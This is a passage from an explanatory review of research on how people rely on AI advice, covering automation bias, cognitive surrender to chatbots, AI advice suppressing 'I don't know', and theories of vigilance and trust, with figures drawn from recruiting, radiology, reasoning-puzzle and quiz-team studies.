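where a measures the AI's precision. At a = 1 the score is useless, and as a increases the probabilities move toward 0 or 1.

The recruiter can follow the AI at no cost, or study the application, which always reveals the right answer but costs her effort C. If a right decision is worth 1 to her, studying is worth 1 − C, so she studies only when the AI leaves her less than 1 − C sure. With C = 0.1, that means less than 90% sure. Working through the model with these numbers gives:

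| AI's precision (a) | AI's own accuracy | Applications she decides without studying | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 2.74 | 85% | 51% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 97% | 90% | 0.7% |

The recruiter makes more wrong decisions with the 85% AI than with the 75% AI, because she trusts it on so many more applications. With an even better AI, the errors fall again. This result assumes that she is always right about the applications she studies herself, although Dell'Acqua expects a weaker form of the problem without that assumption. The assumption also implies that algorithm aversion can only help, since a recruiter who underrates the AI studies more applications herself. In the forecasting experiments on aversion, however, people who relied on their own judgment did worse than the model.

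Dell’Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, solely on the candidates' math ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's math skills, so there was a right answer for each. Recruiters received no AI advice or advice from an AI that was about 75% accurate, 85% accurate or perfect, and their instructions stated its accuracy. They practiced on 12 applications with feedback, then judged 32 for a bonus of up to $20. These are the results for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check, adjusted for differences between the groups:

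| AI assistance | Agreed with the AI | Correct decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20.2 seconds |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 seconds |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 seconds |
| Perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 seconds |

Recruiters with the 75% AI made slightly more correct decisions than those with the 85% AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance. On a 10-point accuracy scale that also took their confidence into account, recruiters scored 7.37 with the 75% AI and 7.16 with the 85% AI. This evidence is somewhat stronger, because chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 6% of the time.

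The recruiters with the better AI did not clearly loaf. They spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI and clicked to reveal information about as often. The main difference was that recruiters with the 75% AI spent ten seconds longer. Learning that the AI was wrong in a quarter of cases may have made them more careful than they would have been alone.

If recruiters with the 85% AI had simply copied it, they would have been right on about 85% of applications instead of 74%, so they lost more by rejecting good advice than they gained by correcting bad advice. Dell'Acqua concludes that the best joint performance may require a lower-quality AI. In this experiment, however, replacing the better AI with the weaker one raised accuracy by about one percentage point, while copying the better AI would have raised it by about ten.

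Dell'Acqua attributes the weaker AI's benefit mostly to experienced recruiters. The AI raised their share of correct decisions by 3.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for less experienced recruiters, but the difference between these gains could be due to chance.

### Wrong advice in medicine

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch and colleagues, tested how radiologists respond to wrong advice. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying findings. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, gives the results:

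| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect of wrong advice but did not remove it. Because every mammogram came with a suggestion, the gap combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. The results are strong evidence of automation bias, but they do not show how hard the radiologists looked, so the cause could have been loafing, trust in the AI or both.

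Doctors trained to use language models can also be misled by them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult correct recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult ones with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Average diagnostic scores were 84.9% with the correct recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones, a difference of 11.6 points, or 14 after adjustment.

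If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the wrong advice lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the other cases. The physicians did not have to use the advice, but about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. This trial had no group without AI either, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below the baseline. It also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

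Physicians do not always work less when a language model is available. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which those with access to a language model spent 519 seconds per case and had a median score of 76%, compared with 565 seconds and 74% for those without it. Both differences could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians with access missed most of that possible improvement, so they seem to have relied on the AI too little, as the recruiters did.

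*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites research by Lee and colleagues in which knowledge workers who were more confident in generative AI put less effort into critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own abilities kept scrutinizing its output. This is a correlation, so confidence in the AI may not have caused the lower effort. People might be more confident in AI on easy tasks, which need less thought anyway. Some users may go further and adopt a chatbot's answer as their own judgment.

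### Handing over part of a demanding task

Wahn and colleagues studied offloading with a task that few people can do completely. Participants saw 19 objects on a screen, six of them highlighted as targets, and chose how many targets to track. The highlighting then disappeared and all the objects moved for 11 seconds. Afterward, participants gained a point for each target they identified correctly and lost a point for each mistake.

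In the first experiment, 26 students chose to track an average of 3.42 targets when working alone. When a computer partner tracked whichever targets they left, they deliberately reduced their effort, choosing an average of 2.68 targets, and tracked these more accurately.

The computer never made a mistake, so participants would have scored highest by giving it all six targets. In the first experiment, they did not know that it was flawless. In the second, another 26 students learned this beforehand, and they also tended to hand over only some of the work. Someone who measured only how many targets participants tracked themselves might conclude that they were loafing, although they would have scored higher by offloading more.

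### When doing less is efficient

If a machine does part of a job well, it may be wasteful for a person to keep working as hard as before. Cymek's 2024 experiments with human inspectors support this view. In one, second inspectors could see the marks that first inspectors had placed on the images. They searched for less time but found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. The pairs also found more targets than people working alone, so the second check helped even though it took less effort.

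Dell'Acqua's model shows how a person can be better off despite making more mistakes. With the numbers used above, the value of the recruiter's right decisions minus the cost of her effort is 0.910 per application with the 75% AI and 0.935 with the 85% AI. She makes more mistakes with the better AI, but the effort she saves is worth more to her than the right decisions she loses. An employer who pays her by the hour may also benefit from the time saved, but a good candidate who loses an interview because of an extra mistake is worse off.

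Researchers can't tell from a drop in effort alone whether people are loafing or working efficiently. They also need to know what people do with the effort they save. A radiologist who spends less time on easy scans might spend more on difficult ones. In the chemical production experiments that Cymek describes, the second inspectors checked less but didn't put more effort into another task that only they were responsible for. This looks more like loafing, although they may have used the time to rest.

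Researchers could also test whether people change their effort when they have good reason to. The recruiters did, spending more time on applications when they knew their AI was less accurate, and so did the people checking documents, who worked harder after a less reliable colleague. The circuit-board experiment could not test this well, because participants received no feedback and were not warned that the robot had become less reliable.

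A hospital could run a better test by having radiologists read old scans with known diagnoses, some with the software and some without. The hospital would tell them that the software is very accurate on one type of scan and weaker on another, and record how long they spent on each scan and how many tumors they missed. Measures of attention, such as eye tracking or brain activity, might help detect radiologists who look at a tumor without noticing it. If the radiologists saved time only where the software was strong, and missed no more tumors than they did without it, they would be working efficiently. If they also cut their effort where they knew the software was weaker, and missed tumors they would have found alone, they would be loafing.

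## Cognitive surrender: taking the AI's answer as one's own

A radiologist who searches a scan for one minute instead of two is loafing, but she still forms her own view. She could also sign the software's conclusion without forming one. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call this cognitive surrender, defined as adopting an AI's output "with minimal scrutiny" in place of one's own intuition and deliberation.

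Surrender differs from loafing because it concerns whose judgment the answer reflects rather than how much work the person does. The two often occur together, but a person can surrender while working hard. For example, a student could spend all evening prompting a chatbot for computer code and never judge whether the code is any good.

Surrender also differs from cognitive offloading. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave illustrates offloading with a calculator, which does the arithmetic while the person does the reasoning. In surrender, the AI makes the decision and the person adopts it without realizing she has handed it over. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says surrender happens when the AI's output replaces the user's judgment instead of supporting it.

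### A third system of thinking

Many psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, which Daniel Kahneman popularized as System 1 and System 2. Shaw and Nave add a System 3, the reasoning that an AI does outside the person's head. They distinguish offloading, in which a person thinks about a problem, gets help from System 3, and works the result into her own reasoning, from surrender, in which she has at most a brief intuition before turning to System 3 and adopts its answer without deliberating.

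It is debatable whether this calls for a third system. People have always taken answers from doctors, books and colleagues, and psychologists already study this as advice-taking. Shaw replies in the Wharton article that a human expert knows one field and is not always available, while an AI answers questions on any subject at any time and rarely expresses doubt. But Shaw and Nave's experiments cannot show that AI differs from other sources in this way, because they did not compare the chatbot with a human adviser or a printed answer sheet.

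Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, compared AI advisers with human ones. Participants discussed reasoning questions with an adviser by text message, and followed a language model 83% of the time and a human 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants, not experts, so this is only modest evidence that people treat AI differently from other good sources of advice.

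### A chatbot that was secretly right or wrong

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, using questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the original test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents, but it actually costs 5 cents. Each question in the experiments had a similarly tempting wrong answer.

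In Study 1, 359 people answered seven questions in a university laboratory. Of the participants, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT in a window beside each question. For each question, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants did not have to open the chat and could type any answer.

Participants with access to the chatbot opened it on slightly more than half the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with access answered 71.0% correctly when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. The last two figures include questions on which participants never consulted it.

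The figure of 79.8% makes the chatbot look more influential than it was. People working alone got more than half the questions wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that the test tempts people to give anyway. Its real influence can be estimated from the drop in accuracy. Being set to wrong lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points overall, and participants consulted it on 52.8% of those questions. If access made no difference when people left the chat closed, consulting it cost them a right answer on

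14.3 / 0.528 = 27

of every 100 questions on which they did so. In most of the remaining cases where they followed a wrong answer, they would probably have been wrong without it.

Shaw and Nave did not ask participants for their own answers before the chat, so nobody can tell which individuals changed their minds. They also inferred surrender from the answers rather than measuring how carefully people checked the chatbot. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, the researchers counted following its answer as surrender, and rejecting that answer and finding the right one as offloading. Across the three experiments, 73.2% of these cases were surrender and 19.7% were offloading. In the other 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but gave a different wrong one. Someone who worked through a puzzle, made the usual mistake and then saw the same answer from the chatbot would count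 as having surrendered. Because the figures cover only cases where the chatbot was wrong, they would also leave out anyone who copied a right answer without reading the question.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence, which averaged 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people working alone. Confidence was not clearly lower among those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot. The confidence of people working alone exceeded their accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The gap was about 26 points for people using the chatbot, which was wrong about half the time.

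### Trust and intelligence

Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers. In Study 1, a person whose trust score was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer after consulting the chatbot. However, participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so some may have reported high trust because they had just relied on the chatbot and believed it had helped them.

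People who scored one standard deviation higher on a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, had about a quarter of the odds of following a wrong answer. They could solve more of the puzzles themselves, which gave them more chances to notice the chatbot's errors, so they may not have been more skeptical. In Study 2, fluid intelligence did not predict how often people followed the chatbot, although trust still did. In Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis of the three studies, the chatbot's errors did more harm to people with high trust and less to people with high fluid intelligence.

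People might also defer to a chatbot because it seems human, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that Shaw and Nave did not test this.

### Time pressure

In Study 2, 485 people answered similar questions, and about half of them had only 30 seconds for each. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one randomly chosen question. The deadline lowered accuracy on that question from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who opened the chat at least twice, it lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong.

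When Shaw and Nave pooled all participants across the studies, the deadline lowered scores by 13.5 points both for people working alone and for people with a correct chatbot. They still conclude that a correct AI reduces the effect of time pressure. Frequent users with a correct chatbot did do much better under the deadline than people working alone, but those users had chosen to use it often.

People followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often with the deadline (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). The pooled results suggest that the deadline mainly hurt those who resisted. People still rejected wrong answers nearly as often when they had a deadline, but those who did were less likely to work out the right one.

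### Payment with feedback

Study 3 tested whether people would resist wrong answers if they had more reason to be careful. Of its 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they were right. The others received neither the bonuses nor the feedback.

With payment and feedback, people who consulted the chatbot still followed most of its wrong answers, but they rejected 42.3% of them, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious of the chatbot.

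Comparing accuracy with and without the chatbot gives a less encouraging result:

| | Correct alone | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback made people more accurate in every column, most of all when they worked alone. When the chatbot was wrong, these people's accuracy was 18.7 percentage points lower than when they worked alone, compared with 11.7 points lower for the group without payment and feedback. The difference between these drops could be due to chance, since each person answered only one question alone, but there is no sign that payment and feedback made the drop smaller. People who received them overrode the wrong chatbot more often largely because they were solving more of the puzzles, and they still missed many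 answers they could have got right.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, but experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that feedback matters a great deal. Participants answered reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. The model was either right or wrong in all of the first four conversations, and the researchers measured whether participants followed it in the fifth. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the model 67% of the time if it had been right and 21% of the time if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people did not learn to avoid a model that had been wrong every time.

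### Giving up "I don't know"

Participants in these experiments had to give an answer, but in ordinary life people can admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how AI advice affects this choice in five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that people rarely describe online, so the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered wrongly.

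In the first experiment, people without AI said they did not know or left the answer blank on 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. The live AI sometimes failed to respond, so the second experiment used recorded wrong answers instead. The rates were then 44% without AI and 3% with it.

The third experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI, participants' confidence averaged 29.6 and they answered 28% of the questions correctly, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. With AI, their confidence averaged 75.9, but they answered 10% correctly. This gap is much larger than the one in Shaw and Nave's Study 1, where people were overconfident even without AI.

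The last three experiments tested payment for accuracy. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by saying they did not know. In the fourth experiment, which reminded them of this before every question, the results were:

| | Said "I don't know" | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment for accuracy | 32% | 28% |
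| No AI, payment for accuracy | 41% | 27% |
| AI, no payment for accuracy | 2% | 11% |
| AI, payment for accuracy | 8% | 16% |

Payment made people ask the AI for help less often, on 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27. It also raised accuracy among those who had the AI and made them slightly more willing to say they did not know, but most of the AI's effect remained. With these percentages, people without AI would lose an average of 3 cents over the six questions, because their right and wrong answers nearly cancel out. People with AI would lose about 36 cents, so they would do better to answer "I don't know" to every question.

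Paying people for accuracy had a similar, small effect on their willingness to say they did not know with or without AI, although Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken this effect. In the fifth experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question, as AI summaries do in search engines. Among people not paid for accuracy, "I don't know" made up 1% of responses from those who saw the AI's answer, compared with 35% from those who did not. An AI's answer can therefore make people less likely to say they do not know even when they have not sought it.

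### Accounts from students and workers

People at work may rely on AI for months, much longer than the minutes a laboratory puzzle takes. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 software engineering students at the University of Victoria in Canada, who built a web application in teams over a semester. The course encouraged them to use AI. The researchers conducted three surveys and four focus groups.

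Many of the students did not know the programming tools the project required, and they had tight deadlines. Some described using AI to get started and ending up with code they could not understand. When the code failed, they asked the AI to fix it, which left them understanding even less. A moderator asked one group what they did with AI output they could not check, and a student answered, "Cross your fingers". Another student tried to check an answer by asking a second AI model.

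These accounts do not fully fit the idea that people take the AI's answer as their own. Nave describes people who do not notice that they have handed over a decision, but the students knew, at least in hindsight, that they had stopped judging what the AI produced. They submitted the AI's work as theirs, but several felt no ownership of it, and one said that it "doesn't feel like my work". Another was ashamed of having to rely on AI.

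Other students kept or recovered their judgment. They mostly credited their knowledge of the programming tools, which some had before the course and others acquired once the teachers relaxed the deadlines. As in the results on fluid intelligence, people who could do the task themselves were better able to notice errors.

All of this evidence comes from the students' own accounts, which were not always consistent. They repeatedly denied letting AI decide the structure of their software, then gave examples in which it had. Cassee and colleagues also say they cannot count how many students surrendered, because they identified the pattern only afterward and never asked about it directly. Some of the students' detachment may have come from the project itself, which a few of them found pointless.

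The finding that people who are more confident in AI report less critical thinking comes from a survey by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. Its 319 participants used generative AI at work at least once a week. They described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically in 59% of them, for example by setting clear goals, revising their prompts or checking the output against other sources.

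The other 41% of tasks were not necessarily cases of surrender. People's reasons for not thinking critically included time pressure and not knowing how to improve an answer in an unfamiliar field, but some tasks were also routine or unimportant. People's reports also don't show how carefully they checked. The survey began by explaining critical thinking with examples, which may have led people to remember more of it, and people who surrender without noticing can't report it.

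*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) relies on students' results rather than their self-reports. It finds that students retained less mathematics when they used generative AI, and argues that calculators and search engines caused no such decline because they left the reasoning to the student. Surrender would explain the difference, but so would less practice, whatever the students thought of the AI's answers.

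### Was it a mistake to follow the chatbot?

One of the students explained that nobody on the team felt they knew more than the AI, "so it was like, why would we not just trust it?" The laboratory participants also had little reason to distrust the chatbot. Nobody had told them that its answers had been altered, and ordinary ChatGPT would probably have solved most of Shaw and Nave's short puzzles. It is often sensible to follow a source that is usually right, even without checking each answer.

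The results of Study 1 show how reliable the chatbot had to be for access to help. If it is right with probability p, people with access can expect to answer

31.5 + 39.5p

percent of the questions correctly, where 39.5 is the difference between their accuracy with a right chatbot and with a wrong one. This is more than the 45.8% that people managed alone if p is greater than

14.3 / 39.5 = 0.36

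So access raised expected accuracy if the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. In the experiment, the researchers deliberately made about half of its answers wrong, and people with access answered about 51% of the questions correctly. They still did better on average than people without access.

If the chatbot had always been right, access to it would have raised accuracy to only 71.0%, mainly because participants left the chat unopened on nearly half the questions. With a reliable AI, they would have lost far more accuracy by not consulting it than by surrendering to its answers.

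The threshold depends on how well people do alone. The same calculation for Study 3 gives 31% for the group without payment or feedback and 53% for the group with both. By these rough figures, an AI that helps careless people can harm careful ones. The calculation assumes that people would follow the chatbot equally often at any level of accuracy, and that they would accept its ordinary mistakes as readily as the ones the researchers planted. It also gives all mistakes equal weight.

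Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and Wharton Executive Education says that deferring may be entirely rational on well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate than people. Surrender therefore describes how someone reached an answer, and does not by itself show that she was wrong to defer.

Marcoccia and colleagues designed their questions to answer this objection. The AI was nearly always wrong, so relying on it could not have been an efficient division of labor. When participants were not paid for accuracy, correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% across the experiments that measured them. Some people must therefore have given up answers they would have got right alone, from memory or by a lucky guess, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge with the AI's guesses.

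This shows that relying on the AI did harm, but not that it was unreasonable given what participants knew. They had not been told that the AI was bad at these questions. A right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one cost 10 cents, so answering made sense for anyone who thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. Participants who had the AI and were paid for accuracy reported an average confidence of 73.5, so most of them were probably acting sensibly on a mistaken belief. That belief was not absurd, since more capable models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) were often right about all but the hardest question when the researchers tested them.

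The belief is easier to criticize where people had evidence against it. Someone who remembered the turtle in *Momo* had a reason to doubt an AI that described it differently, but someone who had never seen the film had none, except perhaps the general knowledge that chatbots invent details. The experiments do not separate these two groups. They also do not show whether people would give up "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually right, in which case giving it up would often be an improvement, or what would happen with larger stakes or subjects other than films.

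People do not always defer to AI. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where the advice was correct 75% of the time, participants overrode it in 30.5% of cases, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. They followed correct advice or overrode incorrect advice in only 64% of cases, so they would have made fewer mistakes by always following the advice.

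## Vigilance: what it asks of a user and when checking pays

Zerilli and colleagues use the term algorithmic vigilance for the attitude that avoids both blind acceptance and needless rejection of AI advice. This attitude takes more than a readiness to object. They associate it with "appropriate levels of trust" in AI.

Vigilance here means active, skeptical engagement with AI advice, midway between opposition and loafing. A vigilant radiologist has to examine the scan herself and also question her own objections, because the software may be right when she disagrees with it.

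### Other meanings of vigilance

Psychologists who study monitoring tasks use "vigilance" to mean sustained attention, the ability to keep watching for rare events over a long period, as a guard watching security screens must. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* treats attention in human-AI teams partly as monitoring progress and detecting errors, and warns that people are prone to fatigue, distraction and overload.

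AI can increase the need for this kind of attention. In *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, a study of AI safety in healthcare, participants worried about "vigilance dependencies", meaning functions that work only if people stay highly attentive. For example, clinicians might have to check every area that software highlights on a chest X-ray. Participants preferred AI that runs in the background and checks clinicians' own readings for errors.

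A user can have sustained attention without algorithmic vigilance, or the reverse. A radiologist could stay alert all day and still accept every label the software gives because she never thinks to doubt one. Another could be too tired to search a scan properly but still ask sensible questions about the software's answers.

Philosophers and psychologists also write about people's epistemic vigilance toward each other. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from other people. They argue that communication would not stay worthwhile without these mechanisms, because speakers sometimes gain by misleading their listeners. They consider incompetence a smaller problem than deception, since other people are generally mistaken no more often than we are. In their view, whether monitoring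 other people's competence is worthwhile depends on how much effort it takes and how reliable it is.

With AI advice, competence matters more than honesty. The radiologist's software has no motive to deceive her, although its manufacturer may want to exaggerate its accuracy. The software may be wrong much more or much less often than she is. She mainly needs to know whether it is right about this shadow. Whether checking helps depends on how much time and effort her checks take and how reliable they are.

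Researchers disagree about how vigilant people are without prompting. In an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, which Sperber and colleagues discuss, participants read supposed definitions of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted while processing the signal tended to remember false statements as true. This suggests that people at first accept what they read and reject it only with further effort. But participants had no use for the knowledge that such a statement was false. In a 2005 experiment, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov used more meaningful statements, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic acceptance disappeared. If AI advice works the same way, people may examine an answer about their own health more closely than one about the color of a turtle in a film.

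Vigilance also differs from general distrust. A user who distrusts AI gives less weight to all its advice, right or wrong, and can do this without reading it closely. Sperber and colleagues call vigilance the opposite of "blind trust", not of trust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people trust strangers not to bump into them but still watch where others are going, mostly without noticing, and become more careful if someone looks aggressive or absent-minded.

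### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a form of trust that people can have in objects as well as in other people. Trusting something to do a job, in this sense, means having "an attitude of not questioning" that it will do it. For example, a person who trusts a climbing rope tends to accept immediately that it will hold, and to turn aside questions about whether she should accept this.

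Trusting something differs from relying on it. A person crossing a muddy field full of holes relies on the ground whenever she puts her weight on it, but she tests each step and so does not trust it. Trust also differs from having a high opinion of something. After another driver hit Nguyen's car head-on, Nguyen relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of the average driver, but could no longer stop worrying about them.

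Nguyen argues that people need unquestioning trust because they cannot check everything. An experienced climber who has stopped thinking about the rope can concentrate on the climb. But such trust also removes a barrier against errors. Someone who follows a shared shopping list without question will buy whatever is on it, including anything a software fault has added.

On this account, a vigilant user temporarily suspends her trust. A radiologist who examines the shadow has stopped taking the software's label for granted on that scan. This is different from trusting the software moderately on every scan. A person who automatically moves halfway toward every AI estimate shows moderate reliance by the usual measure, but she doesn't question any of the estimates.

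Nguyen's account leaves some room for a midpoint, because unquestioning trust comes in degrees. One person may start questioning an AI at the first odd answer, while another needs ten. Someone can also doubt one of a friend's claims about films and still generally trust the friend's knowledge of them. Vigilance could therefore be a midpoint in how easily a user starts to question an AI, even if it is not a midpoint in how much weight she gives its advice. Nguyen is confident that unquestioning trust exists but much less confident about these details.

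Nguyen, following the philosopher Katherine Hawley, also describes a neutral state between trust and distrust, called non-trust. People who distrust something actively question it, while people in the neutral state neither seek out questions nor resist them. Nguyen trusts the sidewalk, distrusts icy ground, and is neutral about an ordinary hiking path, walking along without much thought until it gets bumpy. Actively questioning every piece of AI advice would be distrust in this sense, even if the user thought the AI was excellent.

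*Caveat Usor* ("let the user beware") combines Nguyen's account with epistemic vigilance and applies both to AI. It argues that people can trust AI systems but should never trust them blindly. It defines vigilance as a disposition to suspend trust temporarily when signs of malfunction or unreliability appear. This does not include actively looking for such signs, which would be incompatible with trust.

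This makes vigilance much less tiring, but it works only if errors come with signs that the user can notice. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the chatbot's wrong answers looked much like its right ones. Sperber and colleagues similarly object that people who trust by default and become critical only when circumstances call for it would already need some vigilance to recognize those circumstances. For AI advice, that probably means having at least a rough expectation of the answer, so that a bad one looks odd. A radiologist has such an expectation if she glances at the X-ray before reading the label, but may not if she reads the label first.

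### Do the attitudes form one line?

The 2022 scale places users on a single line, which describes them well only if their opinion of the AI, how much they check its advice and how much they rely on that advice all change together.

Suppose Maria, a radiologist, correctly believes her software is right on 95% of scans. She still checks every scan it labels harmless, because a missed tumor could kill the patient. She trusts the software by Lee and See's definition, because she expects it to help her, but not by Nguyen's, because she questions its harmless labels. Her high opinion of the software fits the appreciation half of the scale, but her checking fits the vigilant midpoint.

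Her colleague Tom thinks the software is poor, but he is behind schedule and signs whatever it produces. His low opinion puts him near opposition, while his lack of effort puts him at the opposite end, with the loafers. The software engineering students who submitted code they could not check, and hoped it was right, were in a similar position. Tom's opinion and effort are not enough to predict what he will do, because he could just as well reject every label without looking.

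The scale might still be a useful summary if Maria and Tom are unusual and people who think highly of an AI generally check it less, even if that relationship is loose. But in the questionnaire study described earlier, people's trust only roughly predicted how often they followed advice. A better test would measure opinion, checking and reliance in the same users and count how many resemble Maria or Tom.

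A midpoint can also be a bad place to be. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Three users each follow exactly 50 of its answers and override the other 50:

| How the user chooses what to follow | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects all the wrong advice | 50 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 70 |
| Chooses at random | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 50 |
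| Accepts all the wrong advice | 30 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 30 |

All three are equally ready to follow the AI, but they differ greatly in discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong. Even the best of them would have done better by always copying the AI, because she rejected 30 right answers along with the 20 wrong ones. To get a good result, a user needs to be able to spot errors and to be as ready to follow the AI as its accuracy warrants.

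Experiments suggest that people's readiness to rely on advice can change separately from their ability to tell good advice from bad. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes work by Hussein and colleagues in which people worked with a simulated swarm of drones. Trust based mainly on the swarm's reliability made people rely on it more, while trust based on seeing how it operated increased correct rejections instead.

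People can take advice more readily and still do worse. *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task* found that people who received advice from an algorithm revised their answers more often than those who received it from other people. Yet they were less likely to solve the problems, even after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty and the accuracy of the advice.

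### Quiz teams that made both errors

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI partners. Each team chose two of 16 AI systems for a match. On the questions that tested how people use advice, the players first agreed on their own answer. They then saw both AIs' answers, with confidence scores and explanations, and gave a final answer.

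The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time. An AI picked at random was right 59.4% of the time, and someone who could always tell which of the two AIs to follow would have reached 77.6%. The players did better than that because they also kept right answers of their own and sometimes found a right answer that neither they nor the AIs had given at first.

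The players still made errors in both directions. When they started out wrong and an AI had the right answer, they failed to use it in 3.9% of 998 cases (about 39). When they started out right, they switched to a wrong answer in 1.7% of 666 cases (about 11). The paper gives a total of 1,440 answers, which is less than 998 and 666 combined, so these counts are best treated as approximate. Telling the players to trust the AIs more might have reduced the first kind of error but increased the second.

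The low rates partly reflect how rarely the players faced a hard choice. In 604 of the 666 cases where they started out right, at least one AI agreed with them. In the other 62, they abandoned their right answer 12.9% of the time. When they started out wrong and no AI shared their mistake, they missed the right answer only 2.0% of the time. But in 31 cases, one AI repeated their wrong answer while the other gave the right one, and they kept the wrong answer 64.5% of the time. Those 31 cases account for about half of the help they missed.

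Players who were confident in a wrong first answer failed to adopt an AI's correct one 16.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% for players who were unsure. An unsure person has little to lose by taking advice, so taking it is weak evidence that she can judge it. Choosing between two AIs that disagree is a better test of judgment. Over the tournament, the share of these choices that players got right rose from 27.1% to 75.0%.

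A team's skill at quizzes did not predict how well it used AI. One strong team relied on the AIs too little, one weak team relied on them too much, and middling teams had the best balance. This is weak evidence because there were only nine teams, and Gor and colleagues also report that stronger players had better-calibrated trust.

In another part of the game, an AI could answer on its own before the humans did, and a wrong answer lost the team points. Teams could mute an AI to prevent this. One team muted its AI immediately after it answered "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence, to a question whose answer was Christ. A muted AI still gave suggestions in the advice rounds, so a team could value its knowledge without trusting it to choose when to answer.

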